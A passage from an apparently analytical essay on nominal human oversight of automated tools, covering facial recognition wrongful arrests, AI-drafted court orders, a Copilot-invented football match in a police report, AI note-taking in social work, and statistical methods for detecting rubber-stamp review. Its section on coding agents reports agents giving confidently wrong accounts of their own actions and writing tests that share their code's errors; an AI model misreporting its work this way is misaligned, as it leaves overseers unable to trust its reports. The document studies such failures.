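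Police arrested Gatlin within a week. He could not pay the $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he was sent back for cutting off an ankle monitor while on release. His public defender, Brooke Lima, noticed that the police report mentioned facial recognition and began to investigate. The prosecutor learned of the lineup video only when an officer mentioned it under questioning, though the police report had referred to it.

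After watching the video in February 2024, Judge Brian May ruled that the court could not use the identification. He found that the detectives had pushed Feldman for an answer, and that Welle had suggested which photo was the suspect's even though a third officer was supposed to run the lineup impartially. Lima asked Shute whether he thought the steps he had taken were a reliable way to identify someone. "I do not," Shute answered. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

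The Post's reporters attribute such cases partly to automation bias, but Shute may not have trusted the software very much. The judge thought a detective had been "over zealous" in trying to solve the crime. Shute had turned to facial recognition because he could not find other evidence, yet the policy required other evidence before he could act on the result. Detectives will often face this problem if they use the software as a last resort, since they will be running searches in the cases with the least corroboration available.

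### When corroboration depends on the match

Police showed Feldman a photo of Gatlin because of the facial recognition match, so Feldman's identification was not independent of it. On paper, however, they had both a match and a witness against Gatlin.

Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, explains how a witness can pick an innocent person even if officers run a lineup properly. Facial recognition software looks for people who resemble the culprit. If it finds an innocent lookalike, the witness may pick that person because of the same resemblance.

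The value of an identification depends on how much more likely the witness is to pick the suspect if the suspect is guilty:

odds of guilt after the identification = odds before × P(pick | guilty) / P(pick | innocent).

Suppose a suspect has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a lineup 60 percent of the time. If police found the suspect through a stolen wallet, an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the other men in the lineup do, and witnesses might pick him 10 percent of the time. An identification would then multiply the odds of guilt by six, raising the chance from 50 to 86 percent. If facial recognition software found the suspect, witnesses might pick an innocent lookalike 50 percent of the time. An identification would then multiply the odds by only 1.2, raising the chance of guilt to 55 percent.

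These percentages are invented. The problem may be smaller with a poor probe image, because the software's candidate may not look much like the culprit. A witness who saw the face clearly could then rule the candidate out from memory, but Feldman had no such memory.

Another problem with his lineup was that the officer guiding him knew whose photo the software had returned. An administrator who does not know which photo is the suspect's cannot steer the witness toward it, but the suspect may still be a lookalike, so an agency that changes only how officers run lineups does not solve Wells's problem.

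Detroit police relied on a witness who had even less evidence to add. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in the city, and a state police examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked Robert Williams from hundreds of photos that facial recognition software returned. BridgeDetroit reports that detectives then showed six photos to a Shinola employee who had watched the surveillance video but had not been present at the theft. The employee picked Williams based on the same footage that the software and Coulson had used, and police arrested the wrong man.

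### Officers' judgment and the Florence cases

In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four arrests that police had made without independent corroboration after a match. One defendant had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the article appeared. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the police, writing, "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods." Several other departments told the newspaper that officers could judge for themselves whether two photos showed the same person.

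An officer comparing faces can eliminate a candidate who looks plainly different, but is much less able to tell the culprit from a lookalike. Clare Garvie, who trains defence lawyers on police use of the technology, says people are poor at distinguishing similar faces they do not know. Coulson made this mistake despite her training, and later testified that she had "loved" the thickness of Williams's lips and the pattern of his facial hair. Officers would do better to use common sense to work out what else should be true if the candidate is guilty, such as where the person's phone was at the time.

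A lawsuit against a Florence detective has tested whether the Constitution requires more than a facial recognition match for an arrest. Prosecutors dropped cheque fraud charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Detective Ryan Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint alleges that Kilmer relied solely on facial recognition, in violation of a department policy that treats matches only as leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

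In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

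The ruling establishes that, if Osorio's allegations are true, the arrest was more than a breach of department policy and Kilmer may be personally liable for it. It does not establish that the allegations are true, because a judge considering whether to dismiss a suit normally assumes that the complaint's facts are. Judicial approval of a warrant is a weak check when the judge does not know that the case depends on a match. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

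A police officer in Reno, Nevada, testified in January 2026 that a facial recognition match required corroboration and that he had none when he arrested a man named Killinger, according to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

Suits are harder to win when police can cite evidence besides the facial recognition match. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her in jail for 10 hours. Police admitted that she was the wrong suspect, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had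 not immediately known of evidence that would have cleared Woodruff, so an officer who looks for less contrary evidence may be easier to defend.

A newer suit alleges that an officer did know of such evidence. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. They obtained a warrant based on a possible facial recognition match and a restaurant employee who picked him from a lineup, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the probe image, Dillon's denial, physical features that differed from the suspect's, and a search of licence plate records that gave no sign of his cars in the county around the time of the incident. These are his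 lawyers' claims, and no court has yet found them to be true.

### Detroit's rules after the Williams settlement

Detroit bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a specific policy. In 2019 its civilian police board approved rules barring arrests based solely on a match. Woodruff was arrested more than three years later. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology to a "rigged lineup." If that is right, officers could satisfy the rules by adding an identification that the match had helped to produce.

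Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) lets the court enforce the new rules for four years. Police may run facial recognition searches only for suspects in serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, so the theft at Shinola would no longer qualify. To make an arrest, officers need independent, reliable evidence beyond a match and a lineup identification.

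The rules deal separately with the ways in which a match can contaminate later evidence:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The suspect may be a lookalike | Officers need independent evidence before they hold a lineup |
| The officer may steer the witness | The person running the lineup must not know which photo is the suspect's |
| The witness may know only the video | Only eyewitnesses may take part |
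| The witness may defer to the software | Officers may not tell the witness that they used facial recognition |
| A judge may not know how weak the match is | The warrant request must include a report on the search |

The report must include the probe image, any changes the examiner made to it, and anything that makes the result less reliable. It must also give the number and dates of other photos of the same person in the database. If the software returns one old photo of a man but not five newer ones, the resemblance may come from the lighting or angle of that photo. A standard warning also states that a result "will always be false" if the database has no photo of the suspect.

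Detroit police require two examiners and a supervisor to approve each facial recognition lead. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police said they introduced the three sign-offs after Williams's arrest, and that only general policies on technology and identification had applied at the time. The reviewers can catch a careless choice, but their approvals are not independent evidence because all three look at the same photos. If the first examiner mistakes a lookalike for the culprit, the other two may make the same mistake.

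### Whether Detroit's practice changed

Detroit police now use facial recognition far less often. They requested 115 searches in 2020, and 60 percent produced a possible match. BridgeDetroit reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure is 91 percent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

The department attributes the fall to the new rules. The timing fits, and the limits on lineups make a match less useful to a detective who has no other evidence. But Woodruff's case had also brought lawsuits and criticism, which could have discouraged officers from running searches even without the new rules. The share of searches that produce a lead seems to have fallen too. If each search still had a 60 percent chance of producing a lead, nine searches would produce one lead or none less than 1 percent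 of the time. Examiners may have become stricter, or detectives may now send them images that are harder to match.

If these figures are complete, they are good evidence that fewer people are at risk of a wrongful arrest, since each lead can contribute to only a few arrests. They don't show whether officers corroborated the leads. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no statistics on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction.

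The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches that violated policy in the week to 4 January 2026. This is the department's own count, and a search can comply with every rule even if a detective later misuses the result. Officers also have a reason not to report violations, because the penalty is dismissal.

Detroit police can still request facial recognition searches from the Michigan State Police. The Detroit department says it includes these requests in its reports to the police board, but outsiders have found that hard to check. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for the number of requests, they estimated that the records would cost $1,000.

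The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to determine whether police had used a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup identification, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The audit should therefore provide the share of one department's facial recognition arrests that lacked independent evidence, which the Post's count could not. The department has confirmed the audit is complete, but it did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

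## Disclosures, surveys and usage logs on general-purpose AI

A facial recognition search gives a detective a list of faces, but a general-purpose chatbot produces text, which a worker can paste into a report or a court order without any sign of its source. Colleagues who review the document may not know that it contains AI output.

A risk score also has one purpose, so its manual can state when staff should open it and what they should do next. A single chatbot can draft a care plan, summarise a hearing or look up a football fixture, and an employer can hardly document a role for each use. Anyone with a browser can also open a chatbot without the employer having bought one.

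Many agencies' controls are poorly suited to general-purpose AI. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials in six German agencies. Project teams went to the data protection or security unit when something changed, such as when they started a project or wanted to process a new kind of data. The units generally did not keep monitoring after they gave approval. Six people from one training course are a small sample, but the gap is easy to see, because a clerk who opens a chatbot has no project to submit and so does not trigger a check.

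Text is also harder to check than a score, because a reviewer can accept or reject a score as a whole but must check dozens of separate claims in a drafted report. Suppose a draft contains five false statements and a careful reader has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each one. The reader will catch all five in only 33 percent (0.8⁵) of such drafts, so the office would still file about two-thirds of them with at least one error.

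### Two faulty orders in federal courts

In summer 2025, two US federal judges withdrew faulty orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them what had happened, and they replied in October. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, described an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving CorMedix. Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, described a temporary restraining order in a case brought by the Jackson Federation of Teachers.

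| | New Jersey | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern, for legal research with ChatGPT | A law clerk, for drafting with Perplexity |
| Rule for staff | A spoken ban on generative AI in research and drafting | The judge named none |
| Check that staff skipped | Several levels of review, including citation checks | Several levels of review, including citation checks |
| Who pointed out the errors | Defence lawyers, 22 days after the order | The defendants, within three days |
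| What the judge changed | A written ban and a stricter review procedure | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach a printout of every cited case |

The intern's research was plainly use beyond scope. The judge and the law school both prohibited it, and the intern told nobody. The Mississippi clerk's case is less clear because Wingate mentioned no rule the clerk had broken. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight", meaning that an early draft had gone onto the court's docket without the final review.

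Both judges had a review procedure, but in each court someone could publish an order without going through it. The drafts never reached the reviewers, so these cases don't show how many AI errors the reviewers would have caught.

Neals's ban is now in writing, so future interns cannot say they were unaware of it. But a clearer rule might not have made much difference in this case, because the intern had also violated what Neals called the law school's strict policy. The ban's limits are also unclear. Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools with built-in AI, which he considers unavoidable. The software that both judges' staff use to check citations also contains AI, so their clerks are supposed to verify its work as well.

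Wingate's printouts are a better control because they can be inspected. A clerk cannot print a case that doesn't exist, and anyone can later check that the attachments are there. The printouts don't prove that anyone read the case or that it supports the sentence citing it.

The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, after both orders. The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. The office told Grassley that it had heard of judges taking action over AI in lawyers' filings but did not systematically track such cases nationally.

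Two letters cannot show how often court staff use AI without permission. In both cases, the errors were found by lawyers who had a strong reason to read every line. Such readers seldom see a welfare office's letter to a claimant, so similar errors there could easily go unnoticed.

### A football match that never took place

Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police recommended excluding the visiting fans, and the city's safety advisory group agreed on 16 October. After public criticism, the police wrote a fuller report for another meeting on 24 October. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

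In a letter to MPs, Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, explained where the claim came from. On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in the UK. The result was emailed that day to the silver commander, who noted it in the policing plan for the match. The intelligence manager also presented it to senior officers on 17 September. Seven weeks after the search, it was still in the report to the safety group. Each person could assume that someone else had checked it, as with the military units in Snook's study.

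In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the force's dedicated intelligence structure had not checked some of the contents of the force's report. The commander responsible for intelligence had taken no part in preparing the report.

Guildford had twice given MPs a different explanation. On 1 December he attributed the claim to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. By his account, he learned about Copilot three days later. Cooke's inspectors heard about it from another interviewee, who called the match "an AI hallucination".

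The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled MPs, but criticised his lack of "professional curiosity". The committee had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told Guildford about it. Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026) records the committee's chair telling the House of Commons that the force had been considering using AI but had not authorised it.

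An auditor who asked the force's leaders about AI would therefore have recorded that the force had none. The managers of Swedish job centres also misjudged what their staff did, but they knew which tool their staff had. Cooke's team gathered about 200 documents and held 20 interviews. An inspectorate can do that after a national scandal, but not for every routine briefing.

The invented match probably did little to cause the ban. It appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the safety group's decision, and Cooke did not find it in the earlier oral briefings. But he thought the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds, and the group intended to use the report to reconsider the ban.

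Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and attributed only one of them, the match, to Copilot. Several others exaggerated real events. For example, the police report described 500 to 600 fans tearing down Palestinian flags when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, so AI may have contributed more than Cooke's list suggests.

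Cooke attributes the error to confirmation bias about how the Maccabi fans would behave. This is close to selective adherence, since officers who already expected trouble had less reason to question a claim that supported their view. A more accurate chatbot might have prevented the invented match without making the officers any more sceptical.

In August 2026 the IOPC, the watchdog for police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Green warned that organisations can blame the person nearest to the tool, but this investigation also covers the people who were supposed to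 check that person's work.

### AI in police reports and statements

Other British police have reportedly used chatbots closer to the decision. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that a senior Derbyshire detective is under investigation for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. In June 2026, police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). To enforce the pause against officers who ignore it, supervisors need some way to tell which statements officers wrote without AI.

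Some police departments let officers use AI to draft reports and rely on the officers to review them. Axon, a maker of body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes a first draft of a police report from the camera's audio, which the officer must review before submitting. The officer's changes would be the best evidence of that review, but as of 2025 Axon had designed the program not to keep the original draft to compare with the final report.

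If an agency keeps only the finished report, a defence lawyer who finds a false sentence in it cannot tell whether the officer wrote it or the software did and the officer missed it. An agency that also kept the draft could compare it with the recording to count its errors, then check the finished report to see how many the officer removed. A list of edits alone would be less informative, because an officer might change nothing in a draft that was already correct, or fix the grammar and leave a false accusation in place.

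### How long social workers spend checking notes

British social workers often use AI with their employer's approval. Transcription tools turn recorded conversations into transcripts or summaries for the case file, and the worker is responsible for the result. According to the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities between spring and autumn 2025.

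In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, reports that some workers spent a few minutes checking the output and others spent hours. Part of this difference could be reasonable, since a long meeting about a child's safety needs more checking than a short telephone call. But the interviews cannot show how many errors remained after quick or slow checks, and Parker considers it unclear how much checking is enough.

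The workers had caught some serious mistakes, including garbled names and a false report that someone had suicidal thoughts. Unlike many reviewers, they had usually been present at the conversation, so like the Allegheny call screeners, they knew something that the software had got wrong. That advantage shrinks if they wait until the following week to check. It also helps less with errors that no single sentence reveals, such as Parker's example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which a worker who reads one summary at a time could easily miss.

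Most of the workers were enthusiastic, largely because the tools gave them more time with families. Parker argues that employers should protect some of that time for checking. Suppose a worker used to spend 60 minutes writing up a visit, and now spends 10 minutes producing the notes and 30 minutes checking them, which saves 20 minutes. If a manager counts only the first 10 minutes and fills the other 50 with extra visits, the worker has no time left for checking. One team leader told the researchers that larger caseloads might follow. Under Lipsky's theory, workers would then shorten their checks, even if the policy on checking stayed the same.

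Employers gave the workers wide discretion over when to use the tools. Some dictated notes between appointments, and others left the software running in internal meetings. Neither practice is clearly a departure where nobody has defined appropriate use. Parker also mentions "shadow use" of general products that include transcription. Local authorities are less likely to pilot or evaluate those products, so they have even less evidence about the errors.

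Parker concedes that AI notes might be as good as those an overstretched social worker would write, or better. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of notes with recordings of the same conversations. Counting errors only in the AI notes could make a useful tool look dangerous.

### What employees admit in surveys

Researchers also survey employees to estimate how common unapproved AI use is, which interviews and scandals cannot show. In a 2025 study, KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked employees about hiding their use of AI and about using it against their employer's policy.

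The difficulty is that someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from a survey. If a proportion *t* of staff use AI without approval, and a proportion *h* of those admit it, then

share who report unapproved use = *t* × *h*.

Survey figures for unapproved AI use can rise because staff have become more honest about it. If half of all staff use AI without approval and 60 percent of them admit it, the survey will show a rate of 30 percent. If the employer then promises not to punish anyone and 90 percent of them admit it, the rate will rise to 45 percent, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

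Survey researchers have a method for sensitive questions called *randomised response*. Each employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but the employer can still estimate the total. If a proportion *y* of staff answer "yes", then

*y* = 0.5 + 0.5*t*, so *t* = 2*y* − 1.

If 70 percent answer "yes", about 40 percent have used AI without approval. With 400 employees, the margin of error for this estimate is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method depends on employees understanding it and trusting that nobody will see how their coin landed.

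A further problem with questions about breaking policy is that the answers depend on the policy as well as the behaviour. If 40 percent of staff use chatbots at each of two firms, but only one firm bans them, that firm has a violation rate of 40 percent and the other has a rate of zero. Employees may also not know the rules. Someone who never heard about a spoken ban like the one in New Jersey would truthfully deny knowingly breaking it.

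Hidden use also covers different kinds of behavior. An employee who presents an AI-written analysis as original work may be deceiving a client, while one who doesn't mention that a chatbot shortened an email probably isn't deceiving anyone with reason to care. We also can't tell from whether employees disclose their use whether they checked the text, because they could hide careful use or disclose use that involved copying an answer without reading it.

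### How developers oversee AI agents

Software developers increasingly delegate work to AI agents that plan a task, edit files and run commands. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised these agents. Twelve used agents every day.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. Some listed actions that the agent must never take, such as deleting certain files, while others accepted the default settings. Developers also worked out a plan with the agent and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Several had learned to do this after an agent made inconsistent technical decisions or misunderstood a vague request.

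Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most did not make a point of reading its reasoning, and those who opened the logs usually only skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this seemed safe on small tasks because the agent finished quickly and the developer could review the result. Developers also had reason to doubt the agent's stated reasoning. One estimated that its explanation of its own actions was wrong 10 percent of the time, though it always sounded confident. Instead of reading everything, some looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

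Reviewing the finished code was difficult too, so some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut is sensible if the tests cover what matters and somebody wrote them independently. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Passing the tests then adds little evidence that the code is correct, just as a witness's identification adds little when facial recognition software has picked out a lookalike as the suspect.

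The researchers at first disagreed about whether such shortcuts were risky or a way of coping, then agreed to describe them as imperfect but necessary for a good enough review. This fairly describes the developers' motives, but the interviews did not measure how many faulty changes got through.

Confidentiality agreements made people at other companies reluctant to take part, so 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers chose experienced users and expect less experienced ones to have more trouble. At the time of the interviews, these developers were giving agents small tasks, and a quick glance would be a weaker check on an agent that works alone for hours.

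### Approval rates and human involvement

Usage logs can cover far more people than interviews. A company that sells agents can count how often users approve the agent's requests, for instance to run a command or delete a file. This is a kind of agreement rate, with the added complication that users can change which requests they see.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 80 are routine and 20 are risky. A developer approves all the routine ones and 15 of the risky ones, for an approval rate of 95 percent. The developer then changes the settings so that the agent no longer asks about routine actions. For the same work, the log now contains only the 20 risky requests, and the approval rate falls to 75 percent, so the developer appears stricter despite making the same decisions about risky requests.

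The approval rate excludes developers who turn off all approval requests, so it misses the people who supervise their agents least. To account for them, the company would also have to report how much work agents do without requiring approval.

A company could instead report the share of its code changes that needed a human to steer the AI or contribute to the work. This measures human involvement, which can be slight. A developer who corrected the agent with one sentence and never read the code could count as having steered it. Conversely, a colleague might have examined every line of a change that the AI made without help.

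This share should fall as agents improve and need less help, even if reviewers become more careful. To find out whether people were scrutinising the code, the company would have to measure the proportion of errors they caught.

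## Detecting nominal oversight from routine records

Few organisations measure how many errors their reviewers catch, but most already keep records that can show where review is probably failing. Studying these records is what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which someone analyses aggregate data over days or weeks to prevent future harm, while a real-time overseer corrects single outputs. An odd pattern can have an innocent explanation, which the analyst should rule out before blaming a reviewer.

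### Agreement rates over time and by reviewer

An analyst can calculate how often each reviewer agrees with the tool each month. Under nominal oversight, this rate would probably be close to 100 percent, or would rise while the tool, the policy and the mix of cases stayed the same. However, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be "ceremonial".

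When reviewers' agreement with the tool rises, the timing can help explain why. If everyone's agreement rate jumps in the month of a software update, the tool may have improved. If each reviewer's rate rises with their own time in the job, the reviewers have probably changed. They may have stopped checking, or learned that the tool is usually right.

Comparisons between reviewers work best when the office assigns cases at random. Suppose each reviewer handles 400 cases and the average override rate is 5 percent, or 20 cases. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4, so roughly 95 percent of reviewers should have between 11 and 29 overrides. A reviewer with two overrides deserves a closer look, as does one with 60, who may be overturning correct recommendations. Large differences are expected if managers give the hardest cases to experienced staff.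 Similar rates don't show that oversight is working, since everyone may be deferring equally, and two offices with the same rate can catch very different numbers of errors.

### Time per decision

Case-management software usually records when a reviewer opens a file and when they decide. The analyst compares this interval with the shortest time in which anyone could read what the policy requires. If a reviewer decides *n* cases a day, has *A* minutes for them, and needs at least *m* minutes to read a file, then

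largest share of files the reviewer could have read = *A* / (*n* × *m*).

Suppose a reviewer decides 120 cases a day and has 360 minutes left after meetings and breaks. The required documents come to 3,200 words per case, which takes eight minutes at 400 words a minute, faster than most people read. Reading everything would take 960 minutes, so the reviewer can read at most 45 of the files (37.5 percent) in full. At least 75 people a day therefore get a decision from someone who has not read their whole file.

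This limit is generous because it allows no time for the unread files. If opening and signing each of those takes half a minute, the share *r* that the reviewer reads must satisfy

8*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) ≤ 3,

since the reviewer has an average of three minutes per case. The largest possible share is then 33 percent.

A short interval on one file is weaker evidence of nominal oversight than the daily total, because the reviewer may have read the documents in another system or on paper and entered several decisions together afterwards. That would explain a ten-second interval, but all the reading would still have to fit into the working day. The daily calculation fails mainly if somebody else, such as an assistant who prepared summaries, did part of the reading.

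A reviewer who reads a third of the files may still catch most of the errors by choosing those most likely to contain them. An organisation that intends to rely on this should write it into the policy, check how well the reviewer chooses, and not tell the public that a person reads every case.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published timing data from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators said they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records. At Cigna, a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") checked the test or treatment on a bill against a list of diagnoses that justified it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a doctor signed the denial.

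Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They signed in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Those months have about 40 working days, or 19,200 minutes at eight hours a day. If the doctor had done nothing else and spent one minute on each file, she could have looked at 16 percent of the claims. At 1.2 seconds each, all 121,000 would take about 40 hours.

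Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. In a fuller statement, Cigna said it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them, and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims. It also said that its medical directors review claims whose codes do not match, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

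This is a reasonable explanation for fast decisions. If coverage depends only on whether two codes match, there is little to read, and most of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's coverage rules. But nobody can examine a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' "review" could only have meant confirming what the software had found. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". The timing data are strong evidence that the doctors were not doing the review that regulators described, but they don't show how many denials were wrong.

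Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, given Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed all claims by three of the six plaintiffs. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

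By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

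### Whether overrides respond to facts the tool cannot see

A reviewer is most useful when the file contains important information that the tool doesn't have. An analyst can pick one such fact and compare override rates in cases with and without it. The software fault in Allegheny County allowed such a comparison by accident, but an agency can also plan one.

Suppose a tool recommends stopping benefits for people who miss appointments, and it cannot read hospital letters that explain the absence. Two offices each receive 2,000 recommendations, and 200 of the files contain such a letter.

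| | Overrides with a letter (200 cases) | Overrides without a letter (1,800 cases) | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 66 (33%) | 54 (3%) | 120 (6%) |
| Second office | 12 (6%) | 108 (6%) | 120 (6%) |

Staff in both offices agree with the tool at the same rate. In the first office, they are 11 times as likely to override it when there is a letter. In the second, a letter makes no difference to how often they override it, so staff there either do not read the letters or do not act on them.

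Before concluding that this is nominal oversight, the analyst should check whether the letters ought to matter. Some may arrive too late to count under the benefit rules, or describe an appointment on a different day. The tool may also have the same information from another source, in which case its recommendations already reflect it.

A caseworker who distrusts families from one neighbourhood may respond strongly to an address the tool didn't see, so a strong response to an unseen fact isn't always good. Before looking at the results, the analyst should therefore choose facts that the policy makes relevant. The facts should also come from records made by someone other than the reviewer. If reviewers note a hospital letter only when they need a reason to override, letters and overrides will be correlated even if the reviewers handle the remaining files carelessly.

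### Jumps at a score cutoff

When a tool turns a score into a recommendation at a cutoff, an analyst can compare decisions just above and just below it, as researchers did in Kentucky and Virginia. Suppose a welfare office's score is supposed to be advisory, but the office investigates 5 percent of families scoring 17 and 95 percent of those scoring 18. The one-point difference then determines the decision in about nine in ten of these borderline cases, and the rest of the file counts for very little.

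A large jump at the threshold is no cause for concern if it results from the policy. Allegheny County makes investigation the default at a score of 18, so some jump there is part of the documented role. Funding rules can also produce a jump if they limit a programme to people above the threshold. A small jump does not establish that review is working, because staff who never open the score would produce no jump.

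Plotting the number of cases at each score can also help. Suppose an office usually has about 100 cases at each score near the cutoff, but after the tool is introduced it has 150 at 17 and 50 at 18. Staff may be changing answers to move people below the cutoff, as one Virginia pretrial officer did. Some scoring forms naturally produce certain totals more often than others, so the analyst should compare the pattern with scores calculated before anything depended on the cutoff.

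### Repeated wording in recorded reasons

Software can easily measure how much of each written reason also appears in other files. If oversight is nominal, the same sentence will probably appear in hundreds of cases, or the reasons will merely restate the score. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, first suspected a careless review because his denial letter was vaguely worded.

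Repeated wording in recorded reasons can be legitimate, because similar cases deserve similar reasons and lawyers often tell agencies to use standard wording. A better sign of real review is a fact from the file that would be false in most other files. For example, "High risk, recommendation accepted" could appear in many files, while "The father moved out on 3 March and the school confirmed it" is specific to one case and can be checked by a second person.

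Kasneci and Kasneci recommend asking reviewers to justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. This safeguard is weaker now that a reviewer can paste a case file into a chatbot and get back a specific, original-sounding reason without reading either one. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer thought about the case.

### The Home Office tool and one-sided reasons

Many systems record a reason only when the reviewer disagrees. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to people's records and recommends what immigration officials should consider doing next. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the tool using documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have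 longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Both rules can distort the log as well as the decisions. Suppose officials receive 1,000 recommendations and have doubts about 100 of them. If rejecting and accepting took the same effort, they would reject all 100. But because a rejection requires an explanation, they accept 40 of them. The log then shows an agreement rate of 94 percent instead of 90, and it doesn't distinguish the 40 doubtful cases from the 900 that nobody questioned.

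The different time limits add to this. After the shorter limit has passed, an official can still change a rejection to an acceptance but not the reverse, so late changes of mind can only raise the agreement rate.

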